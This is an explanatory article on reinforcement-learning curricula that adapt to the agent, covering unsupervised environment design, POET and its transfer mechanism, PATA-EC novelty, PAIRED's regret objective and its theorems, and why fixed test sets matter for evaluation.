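# Environment generators that change with the agent, and why fixed test sets go stale

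## What does it mean for training environments to change with the agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its environment and takes an action. The environment then changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, ending in success, failure or a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less. The return is written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The lower γ is, the more the agent favors immediate rewards over later ones.

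In the textbook setting, the environment stays the same throughout training. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also built systems in which a second process keeps producing new environments as the agent trains and fits them to what the agent can currently do. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave this practice its usual name, unsupervised environment design (UED), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. "Unsupervised" means that the developers state which features of the environment can vary, but not which variations the agent should practise on. Their motivating example is a robot picking objects out of a warehouse bin. Developers can easily state that the objects' positions vary, but they can't list in advance every way the objects might lie on top of each other. Dennis and colleagues concede that UED may be unnecessary where a designer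 can list the important cases, as in many games.

### A maze with movable parts

Their main test bed is a small maze, which can illustrate most of the ideas that follow. The grid is 15 by 15 tiles with a solid outer wall, leaving 13 × 13 = 169 tiles inside. These hold the agent's starting position, a goal and up to 50 pieces of wall. The agent receives only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and the direction it is facing, so it needs some memory of where it has been. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 250 steps allowed, an agent that reaches the goal at step 25 gets 0.91, one that reaches it at step 250 gets 0.1, and one that never reaches it gets 0.

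The free parameters of this environment are the positions of the start, the goal and the walls. Fixing all of them gives a level, which is one fully specified environment instance, here a single maze. The level space, written Θ, is the set of all levels these parameters can express, and θ is one member of it. Even this toy environment has more than 10⁴⁷ levels (some of them impossible to solve), counting the ways to place a start, a goal and at most 50 walls on 169 tiles. No agent can train on more than a tiny fraction of these levels, so something has to select them. *PACE* (2026), a recent method in the same line, uses the same argument to motivate its approach.

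Dennis and colleagues formalize this by adding the level space Θ to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decision problems in which the agent receives only part of the information about its situation. They call the result an underspecified POMDP, the tuple ⟨A, O, Θ, S, 𝒯, ℐ, ℛ, γ⟩. In the maze, A is the set of actions, such as turning or stepping forward. S is the set of states, meaning where the agent stands and which way it faces, and O is the set of observations, the 5-by-5 patches. The transition function 𝒯 gives the next state from the current state, the action and the level θ. It depends on θ because the walls differ between mazes, so the same step forward can succeed in one maze and fail in another. The observation function ℐ turns a state into what the agent receives, ℛ assigns the reward, and γ is the discount factor. Choosing a θ from Θ gives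 an ordinary POMDP.

Strictly, the free parameters may change at each time step within an episode. In one example from the 2020 paper, extra forces push a simulated robot at every time step. In the maze, the parameters stay fixed until the episode ends. The agent does not receive θ itself. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on these methods, explains that θ is left out because the formalism is meant for studying how agents cope with settings unknown to them.

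Nothing so far determines which mazes the agent practises on. The student is the agent in training, and p_t(θ) is the probability that it gets level θ at step t of training. U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. At step t, the student is learning to raise the average of U(π, θ) over levels drawn from p_t. The generator is the process that makes or chooses those levels, and papers also call it the teacher or the adversary. This notation remains in use, as papers such as *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still start from the underspecified POMDP of 2020.

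### Three ways to supply the levels

The oldest arrangement is a fixed list of environments. Suppose a designer draws twenty mazes by hand, some easy and some with long winding corridors, and the student trains only on these, so that p_t is the same at every t. Early in training, the student moves more or less at random. It almost never reaches the goal in the winding mazes, so nearly every episode there returns zero and the student learns only from the easy mazes. Later, the student solves all twenty, but its training return is the same whether it has learned to navigate or only to recognise twenty layouts. According to Jiang, deep reinforcement learning agents in general easily overfit to their training environments, and they stop learning once they have mastered the set.

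Domain randomization replaces the fixed list of levels with a new level sampled before each episode. The sampling distribution is fixed, often uniform, and does not depend on the student's progress. Memorising layouts no longer helps, since the same maze practically never comes up twice. The method has a good record in robotics, where it helps policies trained in simulation work on physical robots, and Jiang calls it an often strong baseline.

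Random mazes work well enough for a student early in training. Randomly scattered walls mostly leave a way through, and a slightly bent line from start to goal will often do. This becomes a problem later in training, because the student still gets the same kind of maze. Random placement rarely lines walls up into a corridor, let alone a system of corridors with dead ends. When Dennis and colleagues tested students trained on random mazes in two demanding layouts that a person had designed, Labyrinth and Maze, the students solved none of their trials. The same students did fine on mazes that were new only in their number of walls.

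Generating a grid at random also requires choosing how to randomize it. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 169 tiles is a wall, the grid gets about 84 walls and often has no route to the goal. If 50 walls are dropped on randomly picked tiles, with overlaps allowed, it gets about 43 and usually has a route. The two procedures train quite different students. This supports Jiang's criticism that the distribution behind domain randomization is arbitrary, and that the levels most useful for learning may appear rarely or never.

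Averaging is a further weakness, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the distribution. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, in which a score of 75 or more counts as success and a score of 0 or below as failure. One policy scores 75 on every level. Another scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The second has the higher average, 80 to 75, although it fails a level that the first one solves. Training a student for the best average over random levels therefore does not discourage policies like the second.

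In the third arrangement, the generator responds to the student. Dennis and colleagues express it as a function Λ, the environment policy, that takes the student's current policy and returns a distribution over levels. In the notation above, p_t = Λ(π_t). Training on these levels changes the student, which in turn changes the distribution. Such a generator can start by placing the goal three tiles away in the open. Once the student gets there reliably, the generator can move the goal behind a wall, then round two corners, then to the end of a corridor with a false turning. A late student can thus practise on mazes that random placement would very rarely produce.

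Adapting environments to the agent can help it learn, but only if the generator has a sensible objective. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes unsupervised environment design (UED) as a game in which a teacher picks levels to maximise a utility that depends on the student and the level. If the utility is constant, the teacher has no basis for choosing between levels, and UED reduces to domain randomization, in which the generator does not react to the student. If the utility is the student's failure, the generator becomes what *COvolve* (2026) calls a minimax adversary, which proposes the level where the current policy does worst. In a maze, it can do this by walling in the goal, but then the student learns nothing at any stage of training. Much of the later research concerns better objectives. The best known is regret, the gap between the highest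 return possible on a level and the return the student gets there.

Researchers were evolving problems and solvers together before the term unsupervised environment design (UED) existed. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of maze-running agents. Each population had its own minimal criterion, a basic condition comparable to surviving long enough to reproduce. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and agents that could solve them, without an overall objective or an archive of novel behaviours. POET (2019) evolved obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, still describes UED as a form of co-evolution, but a lopsided and cooperative one, because the teacher's role is to help the student improve.

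### Scoring the student on levels that do not change

A generator that reacts to the student makes performance harder to measure. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that when the levels depend on the student's learning history, the student's optimization problem also changes over time. As a result, the training return no longer measures progress. A student might average 0.6 on open mazes in its first week and 0.6 on harder mazes full of corridors in its tenth. It has improved a great deal, but its training curve is flat. Comparing students is also harder, because two students that start from different random weights will get different levels from the same generator, and neither student's average measures how it would have done on the other's mazes.

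The usual remedy is a fixed test set, a group of levels that the researchers choose before training, leave unchanged, and use only to score the student. Performance on these levels without further learning is called zero-shot transfer. Jiang's definition rules out gradient updates on the test level, which would change the student's policy by adjusting its network. The student may still move about the maze and remember what it has met.

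Dennis and colleagues tested the students on six kinds of maze. Two had a number of walls outside the range the students had trained on. Four Rooms was a simple layout that random placement could produce but is unlikely to. A person designed the other three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, to be hard. Each method produced five students from different random seeds, and each student got ten trials per maze. The researchers chose their algorithms' settings using separate validation mazes, including another labyrinth and a nine-room layout, so that the settings would not be tuned to the test mazes.

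Test levels may also lie outside the level space. Jiang gives the example of mazes larger or more densely walled than any in Θ, and argues that a student can still succeed in them as long as the observations and the rules of movement carry over. He assumes no target tasks. UED starts from a level space alone, whereas older work on automatic curricula picks training tasks to improve performance on a known set of tasks. The choice of test levels in UED therefore reflects the researchers' judgement about which mazes matter.

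A theorem in the 2020 paper by Dennis and colleagues links how we rank policies to how we weight levels. It covers any ranking that meets two mild conditions: it never prefers a policy whose best result is worse than another's worst, and it treats policies with the same certain result as equals. For deterministic policies in a finite problem, every such ranking is equivalent to comparing average returns over some distribution of levels, which may depend on the policy being evaluated. On this account, deciding what counts as a good policy is nearly the same problem as deciding how to weight the levels. A fixed test set is one solution, in which the distribution is the same for every policy.

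We call that distribution q. The test score at step t is the average return of π_t over levels drawn from q. Unlike p_t, q stays fixed during training. This is useful because the test mazes are the same in the tenth week as in the first, so any change in the score has to come from the student or from luck in the trials. Meanwhile, p_t has moved from open floors to corridors, and if the level space is large enough, it may move on to mazes unlike any in q, which the researchers chose before any of these changes. If p_t keeps changing, what can we still learn about the student from its score on unchanged levels?

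## How does POET breed obstacle courses and walkers together?

How much we can learn from an unchanged test depends partly on how the training levels change, and the main methods change them in different ways. The oldest is the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET). It keeps a growing list of obstacle courses and gives each course its own simulated walker, so it trains many agents instead of one (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019).

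POET builds on Brant and Stanley's system of mazes and maze-runners, with two changes. The older system kept a maze only if a current agent could solve it, and nothing pushed an agent to improve on a maze it had solved. POET accepts a course that no walker can finish yet, as long as one of them makes some progress, and then trains a walker on it.

### The walker and its courses

The walker is a body on two legs in a two-dimensional world, and it has to get from the left end of a course to the right. Motors move its hips and knees. Its neural network has about 2,800 weights and receives 24 numbers: ten distance readings of the terrain ahead and fourteen measurements of the body's own position and movement. At each time step the reward is

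130 × Δx − 5 × Δhull angle − 0.00035 × torque,

where Δx is the distance moved forward. The walker thus gains by advancing, and loses a little by tilting its body or straining its motors. A fall costs 100 points and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends at the finish line or after 2,000 time steps. The score is the sum of the rewards, and a course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230.

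A short list of numbers describes each course: the lowest and highest stump, the narrowest and widest gap, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. The program uses a random seed to draw the obstacles from these ranges, and stores the seed so it can rebuild the course exactly. The numbers and the seed together specify one level. Every run starts from a single flat course and a walker with random weights.

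### The main loop

At every iteration, POET trains each walker on its own course. At longer intervals, it makes new courses and tries the walkers on each other's courses.

The training uses evolution strategies (ES), a method that needs only the total score of an episode. Let w be the walker's weights and E(w) its score. One ES step makes n = 512 copies of w, adds random noise σεᵢ to each copy, runs every copy on the course, and changes w by

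α × (1/nσ) × Σ E(w + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

where σ sets the size of the noise and α is the learning rate. Noise that led to a high score gets a large weight in the sum, so w shifts towards the copies that did well. (The actual program replaces the raw scores with ranks first, which makes the steps less erratic.) Wang and colleagues note that another reinforcement-learning algorithm could take the place of ES.

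Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) published the scores of one real course in *POET*, an article on Uber's website, so we can follow that course through the rest of the loop. At iteration 400, the walker on this flat course scored 298. A course may reproduce once its walker scores at least 200, which generally means the walker can reach the end, so this one qualified. POET copied the course's numbers, changed some of them and picked a new seed. Under the mutation rules, the first stumps on a course have heights between 0 and 0.4, and each later mutation moves a limit of that range up or down by 0.2. The child course had small stumps and received a copy of the flat course's walker.

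POET can make 512 such children in one round and discards most of them. It keeps a child only if the copied walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. Below 50, the course is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300 it is too easy. The child with the stumps passed with 207. A score of 230 already counts as solved, so POET may still keep a course that the walker solves on its first attempt.

POET then ranks the surviving children by novelty. It treats each course's numbers as a point in space and measures novelty as the average distance to the five nearest courses, past or present. (One sentence in the 2019 paper gives priority to the children with the lowest scores, but the paper's pseudocode and the Uber article both rank by novelty.) Starting with the most novel child, POET tries every current walker on it, both unchanged and after one ES step, and pairs the child with the best of them.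 It then checks the limits of 50 and 300 again, in case the course is too easy for another walker. Children that pass join the list until the round's quota is full. The list holds 20 courses in the main experiments, and the oldest drop out to make room.

### A gait learned among stumps

POET also tests walkers from established courses on other established courses, and a walker that outperforms a course's current walker replaces it. Wang and colleagues call this transfer. A direct transfer moves a walker unchanged, while a proposal transfer first trains it for one ES step on the new course.

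Transfer between the flat course and its child, a course with stumps, helped a walker escape a local optimum. On flat ground, the parent's walker had learned to move forward in a crouch, without ever standing up. An upright gait would have been faster, but small changes to the crouch did not lead to it. On the stump course, the inherited crouch made the walker stumble. Over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump, and by iteration 1,175 it scored 304 on that course. POET then transferred this walker back to the flat course, where it scored 311, and further training there raised its score to 349.

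For comparison, Wang and colleagues kept training the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers. Its score reached 309, and its gait did not change substantially. Practice on a harder course had therefore raised the score the walker could reach on an easier one, which could not have happened in a curriculum that runs only from easy to hard. This is a single case, chosen because it is striking. It also shows that a pass mark can be coarse, since the flat course counted as solved at scores of 298, 309 and 349.

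### Could a simpler method have solved the same courses?

Wang and colleagues tested whether ES could solve POET's courses without the population. They took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps. They ran ES on each five times from random weights, for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, whereas POET's walkers had scored above 230. The walkers trained by ES alone moved forward a little and then froze in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the 100-point penalty for falling. On a staircase of oversized steps and on a course mixing gaps with stumps, the best ES scores were 24.0 and 19.2.

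The direct-path control is a fairer comparison because it gives the walker a curriculum. The walker starts on flat ground, and each time it scores 200, every obstacle parameter either stays the same or rises by one mutation step towards the target course. Wang and colleagues drew six targets from each of three POET runs and gave the control five attempts at each. They rated the targets by three conditions: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0 and a roughness of at least 4.5. All three thresholds exceed the values in the standard hard course for this walker. A course that meets one condition is "challenging", two make it "very challenging" and three "extremely challenging".

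The control often solved the challenging targets but failed on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. As the difficulty rose, the courses it did solve lay further from the target. Each attempt had as many ES steps as POET had used along the target's line of ancestors. That limit is reasonable, but it leaves out the steps POET used on courses that turned out not to lead to the target, which nobody could have identified in advance.

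Wang and colleagues also ran POET three more times with transfers switched off. These runs produced no solved courses in the extremely challenging class, and they covered less of the level space. The researchers measured coverage by sampling 1,000 courses from each difficulty class and computing how far each lay from the nearest course that a run had solved. The difference in coverage is highly significant by their test (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but the p-value is so small because the test used 3,000 sampled courses. There were only three independent runs with transfers and three without, so the absence of extremely challenging solutions is the more persuasive result.

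Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) examined why transfers help in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*. They used PINSKY, a version of POET for a small dungeon game in which the agent must carry a key to a door while monsters chase it. They grouped the generated levels by features such as the number of walls and the length of the route, then traced the transfers of agents between levels. Most transfers were between similar levels. Yet in the six runs that kept POET's filter against levels that are too easy or too hard, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels had involved a transfer from a different group. They conclude that these rarer transfers are crucial. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because no run blocked transfers between groups while allowing transfers within them.

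Agents also moved backwards, from a harder level to the level it was bred from, as in the crouching case. One level was solved only after an agent transferred in from its harder offspring, where a monster stood directly on the shortest path. That agent never solved the harder level.

### What counts as a new course?

POET's original novelty measure compares the numbers that describe two courses. This works only when somebody can list the relevant numbers by hand, and it can count a cosmetic change as a new challenge. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with a measure based only on how the walkers perform. This was necessary partly because *Enhanced POET* also switched to generating the terrain with a small neural network, which has no short list of obstacle sizes to compare.

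The measure, called PATA-EC ("Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization"), is based on the idea that a course poses a new kind of problem if it changes how the walkers rank. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps.

To compute PATA-EC for a course, the program runs every current and archived walker on it. It clips each score to a lower and an upper bound, because differences between two outright failures, or between two easy successes, are irrelevant to learning. It then replaces the scores with ranks and spaces the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is again its average distance to the five nearest courses.

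Suppose there are five walkers, A to E, and the bounds are 50 and 300. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Walker | Flat: score | Flat: rank value | Rough: score | Rough: rank value | Stumps: score | Stumps: rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320, cut to 300 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.5 | −80, raised to 50 | −0.5 |
| B | 270 | 0.25 | 235 | 0.25 | 90 | −0.25 |
| C | 240 | 0 | 190 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
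| D | 200 | −0.25 | 150 | −0.25 | 180 | 0.25 |
| E | 120 | −0.5 | 70 | −0.5 | 240 | 0.5 |

Every walker does worse on the rough course than on the flat one, but they rank in the same order on both, so the distance between the two courses is 0. The old measure would have counted the extra roughness as a difference. On the stump course the order reverses. The differences from the flat course are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, so the distance is √(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = √2.5, or about 1.58, the largest possible with five walkers.

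As a result, novelty now depends on which agents are in the population. If E had never evolved, the stump course would look less unusual, so the same course could count as new in one run and familiar in another.

Wang and colleagues tested PATA-EC on the original courses, where they could compare it with the hand-made measure. PATA-EC led to the same diversity and difficulty but took 82.4% more computation, counted in ES steps. They consider the extra computation acceptable because the hand-made measure was designed for exactly these courses, while PATA-EC needs no knowledge of the terrain.

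A stricter transfer rule, introduced in 2020, let POET reach the same results with 79.7% of the computation. Under the original rule, a visiting walker could take over a course if it beat the resident either immediately or after one ES step. Scores vary by chance, so a visitor could win by luck, and POET ran the extra ES step at every attempt. Under the new rule, the visitor must beat the best of the resident's five most recent scores before it gets the ES step, and again afterward.

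The share of residents replaced fell from about 50% to 22%. The first paper had reported that roughly half of about 18,900 replacement attempts per run succeeded, and presented this as a sign of how often transfer adds value. Wang and colleagues later said that such a high rate suggests many false positives. Transfer still matters, as the runs without it show, but many of the original replacements were probably noise.

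### Objections to POET

Wang and colleagues set the thresholds of 50, 200, 230 and 300 by watching this particular walker, and defend them only as sensible for the task. *Enhanced POET* made the novelty measure general but kept the minimum and maximum scores. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) count this reliance on hand-set thresholds among POET's main weaknesses. Their method, ACCEL, avoids a hand-set range by selecting levels by estimated regret.

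Results from PINSKY support the objection. Its dungeon game gives few rewards, so filtering levels by a range of scores was of little use, and Dharna and colleagues had to invent another filter. They rejected a level as too easy if an agent acting at random could beat it, and as too hard if a search program that plans its moves could not. When they removed the filter, most new levels were alike. The share of levels solved fell from 83–90% to 61% in the version with one door, and from 29% to 10% in the version with several. Some of the unfiltered levels may have been impossible, which would make the drop look worse than it was, and they ran each version only once without the filter. Still, POET seems to depend on a filter that somebody has to redesign for each new domain.

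A second complaint is that POET requires a lot of computation. A run of the original POET took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and a run of Enhanced POET took about twelve days on 750. The ES steps alone in an original run can total up to 258 million episodes (25,200 iterations × 20 courses × 512 copies). Wang and colleagues respond that the work divides easily among processors because each walker trains independently. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL reached levels of comparable complexity with less than 0.05% of the training samples, on a single graphics processor. They compared ACCEL with published figures for POET and did not run POET themselves, citing the computation required.

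A harder problem is that every target in the tests against simpler methods was a course that POET had already solved. POET's success rate was therefore 100% by construction, and the simpler methods could only match it or do worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some analysis after the fact is unavoidable because POET does not aim at any course chosen in advance, and they concede that it cannot guarantee reaching such a course.

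*Enhanced POET* at least chose its test courses by a fixed rule. From each of five runs, it took one course solved early, one solved midway and one solved late, picking the course with the lowest initial score in each part of the run. It then tried to solve these 15 courses with ES and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each algorithm was trained both directly on the course and through a curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in steps of 2%. Both had the same budget as POET, this time including POET's transfer attempts. Both could solve early courses, and PPO solved some of the middle ones, but neither solved the late ones.

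This is good evidence that POET reaches courses that ordinary training does not. It doesn't show how well POET would do on a hard course that someone else chose. This is less of a problem for the comparison between POET with and without transfers, because both versions generated their own courses.

The main objection to POET for testing is that it does not produce a single walker that can handle all the courses. When Wang and colleagues ran the walkers from 80 solved courses on all 80, the walkers mostly failed on courses created much later than their own and had limited success on earlier, often easier ones. Dharna and colleagues also found no agent in PINSKY that could solve all the levels, and they suspect that their network design may rule out truly general policies. As a possible remedy, the 2019 paper suggests that future work score walkers on several courses combined.

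Specialist walkers have some advantages. A POET walker always acts the same way in the same situation, so once it has solved a course, however intricate, it will solve that course every time. ACCEL trains a single agent for all levels, and Jiang reports that this agent had difficulty with extremely challenging courses that POET's specialists had solved. He takes this as a sign that specialists can do better than a generalist.

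POET's population of walkers complicates the use of a fixed test set. With 20 walkers, researchers can run one of them on all the test courses, but this could make a successful run look poor. They can also credit each course with the best score that any of the 20 achieves there, but this doesn't guarantee that any single walker can handle more than a few of the courses.

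## How does PAIRED make levels that are hard but solvable?

POET produces many specialist walkers. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a single student for the whole level space, so researchers can easily test it on a fixed set of levels. PAIRED also replaces POET's hand-set score limits with a comparison between two agents.

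The comparison is meant to avoid impossible levels, such as the walled-in goals made by a minimax adversary, which is rewarded when the student fails. In a small maze, a program can easily check each level beforehand by searching for a route. But Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that determining whether a level can be solved is often intractable in complex environments. PAIRED instead has a second agent try the level.

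### Three learners and one score

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once: the protagonist, which is the student; the antagonist, which is another agent with the same task and the same kind of network; and the adversary, which generates the levels. In the maze, the adversary places the start, then the goal, then up to 50 pieces of wall, one per step. Unlike the two agents, it observes the whole grid.

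When a level θ is finished, the student and the antagonist each play several episodes on it. The program then estimates the student's regret as

Regret(θ) ≈ (antagonist's best return on θ) − (student's mean return on θ).

The adversary and the antagonist both receive the regret as their reward, and the student receives its negative. All three networks update, and the adversary builds another level. Neither the student nor the antagonist can affect the other's return, so each in effect learns to raise its own. Dennis and colleagues also tried giving these two agents the plain maze reward while the adversary still earned regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex mazes, perhaps because regret is a noisy reward that depends partly on the other agent's luck.

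Strictly, regret compares the student with the best possible policy for that level:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

The best policy is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist in its place. Taking the antagonist's best episode makes sense in a maze, where a single success proves the return is achievable. But if both agents fail on a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero, just as it is for an impossible level.

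### Four mazes to choose from

In this example, the adversary can choose among four mazes. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the maze reward given earlier, 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ 250), without discounting. For simplicity, the antagonist doesn't improve.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Student's mean, early | Regret, early | Student's mean, later | Regret, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
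| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Just beyond the student | 0.91 | 0 | **0.91** | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Far beyond the student | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | **0.46** |

Early in training, the adversary gets the most reward from the maze that is slightly too hard for the student. It gets nothing from the impossible maze, because the antagonist fails there too, and almost nothing from the easy one, because both agents succeed. The antagonist can solve the maze that is far too hard for the student, but it needs 150 steps, and slow solutions earn little reward. An adversary rewarded only for the student's failure would have no reason to prefer either of the hard but solvable mazes to the impossible one, because the student's return is zero on all three.

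Later, the student solves the third maze in about 35 steps, and its regret there falls to 0.04. The far maze now gives the adversary the most reward, although it hasn't changed. The adversary has to move to harder mazes to keep its reward up, which produces a curriculum without anyone setting a schedule.

The progression from easy to hard depends on the bonus for speed. If every success scored 1 regardless of speed, the adversary would get 1 for either hard maze at the start, and could just as well begin with the far one. Speed is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a short route can be hard to find.

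### A robot under disturbance

Dennis and colleagues also compared PAIRED with minimax training on the hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The adversary applies extra torques to the robot's joints at every time step, so a level is a sequence of torques. The adversary chooses them without observing the robot, and under PAIRED the student and the antagonist face the same sequence. The agents first trained for 100 iterations without these torques. Over the next 300 iterations, the limit on the adversary's torques rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength, and training then continued at that limit.

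At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the student's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also lowered the reward but kept the task feasible. When the researchers varied the robot's mass and friction, the students trained with PAIRED performed better than those trained with the minimax adversary.

The hopper experiment shows that PAIRED can avoid impossible tasks outside a grid. It is weaker evidence that PAIRED is the best way to train a robust hopper, because the experiment removed the careful limits on the adversary's strength that minimax training needs, and the researchers did not include a hopper trained on random torques.

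### What the theorems promise

A minimax regret policy makes the largest regret over all levels as small as possible:

π_MMR ∈ argmin over π of [max over θ of Regret(π, θ)].

A two-level example from the 2020 paper shows how minimax regret differs from guarding against low scores. A score of at least 75 counts as success, and a score of 0 or below counts as failure. Policy A scores 0 on both levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. A has the higher worst score, although it never succeeds. Minimax regret selects B because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A.

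The first theorem states when this works in general. Let successful returns lie between S_min and S_max, and failing returns between F_min and F_max, with F_max < S_min. The spread within each class must be smaller than the gap between the classes:

max(S_max − S_min, F_max − F_min) < S_min − F_max.

There must also be some policy π* that succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, every minimax regret policy also succeeds on all those levels.

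On any level, π* falls short of the best return by at most the spread within a class, so its regret is always smaller than the gap. A minimax regret policy's largest regret can't exceed that of π*. Failing on a solvable level would mean a regret of at least the gap, so a minimax regret policy never fails on one.

The theorem's conditions are easy to violate, and it does not cover the maze, the paper's main test bed. Successes there earn between 0.1 and almost 1, while failures earn 0, so the spread among successes is about 0.9 but the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. Giving up on the far maze in the table gives a regret of 0.46, while wandering for 150 extra steps in an easy maze gives 0.54. A policy could therefore reduce its worst regret by accepting failure in the far maze to avoid the delay in the easy one. An undiscounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure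 would meet the condition.

A second theorem connects minimax regret to PAIRED's training. It concerns a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no learner can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The theorem also requires the antagonist and the adversary to be a joint best response to the student, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing together. Writing π^P for the student (the protagonist) and π^A for the antagonist, we then have

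π^P ∈ argmin over π^P of {max over π^A and θ of [U(π^A, θ) − U(π^P, θ)]},

so the student plays a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as one player in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, and applies the classical minimax theorem.

A simple case shows why the joint condition is needed. Suppose the adversary builds only impossible mazes and both agents fail on every maze, solvable or not. A better agent would still fail on the impossible mazes, and a solvable maze would still give zero regret because neither agent can solve it. No learner can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The joint condition excludes it because the adversary could switch to a solvable maze while the antagonist switched to a policy that solves it. Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the student does at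 least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little when the antagonist is weak.

### Would such a student still need a test?

If both theorems applied, the student would succeed on every solvable level in the level space Θ, so testing it on levels drawn from Θ would reveal little.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for imperfect training. If a student observes the full level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then its average return is within ε of the best achievable under any distribution over Θ, including the test distribution q. If the student sees only part of the level, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy can avoid. Training for the best average return doesn't guarantee this, because failing on a rare kind of level barely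 changes the average.

Researchers would still need tests for levels outside Θ. The hopper's changed mass and friction were outside Θ because its adversary controlled only torques. Researchers would also need evidence that training had come close to a minimax regret policy. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, current regret-based methods did not always find one.

### Why training seldom gets there

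Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning together may never converge. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach a Nash equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues' analysis assumes a finite set of deterministic policies, but PAIRED in practice adjusts the weights of neural networks. Regret is neither convex in the student's weights nor concave in the adversary's, so the minimax theorem does not apply.

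Their alternative replaces the network that builds levels with a list of probabilities y over a fixed set of levels. Training then solves

min over x, max over y of Σᵢ yᵢ × Regret(π_x, θᵢ) + αH(y),

where x stands for the student's weights. H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, and α sets its importance. The entropy term gives the adversary a unique best choice of y for any student. Under further assumptions, Monette and colleagues prove that training finds a point where neither side can improve noticeably by small steps. This is a real advance on PAIRED, but a much better student might still exist far from that point. Their practical version also relaxes the proof's assumptions, usually by swapping new levels into the list, because this performs better.

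The adversary also has a hard learning problem. It makes 52 placements in each maze before it receives one reward, and the reward for the same maze changes as the two agents learn. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the adversary often settles on a narrow range of designs.

Dennis and colleagues had a worse problem with a variant in which the adversary went through the 169 tiles in order, choosing what to put on each. The paths that agents solved averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version the researchers adopted. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so both agents fail and regret stays at zero. If so, training had reached something close to the helpless equilibrium described above.

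Dennis and colleagues tried to improve PAIRED with a stronger antagonist, using whichever agent in a population did best on each level, but the mazes became less complex and the students transferred less well. The researchers suggest that the adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist whose identity keeps changing. This explanation fits the second theorem, but they did not test it separately.

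An antagonist can also get too far ahead of the student. Mediratta and colleagues ran PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the adversary sets the 12 control points of a track. The student fell behind early and never recovered. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, but after 5 million the student still could not drive simple round ones. The antagonist, trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks, drove them easily. Jiang also found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The student did not learn to drive these tracks even though they were solvable and had high regret, so high regret doesn't guarantee that a level is useful for learning.

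To improve PAIRED, Mediratta and colleagues rewarded all three networks for keeping their actions varied, and added a term to the student's training that pulls its policy towards the antagonist's. Together, these changes raised the average success rate on twelve test mazes from 0.24 to 0.59. Copying the antagonist without the reward for variety lowered it to 0.18. The best combination differed between environments, so it needs tuning for each one.

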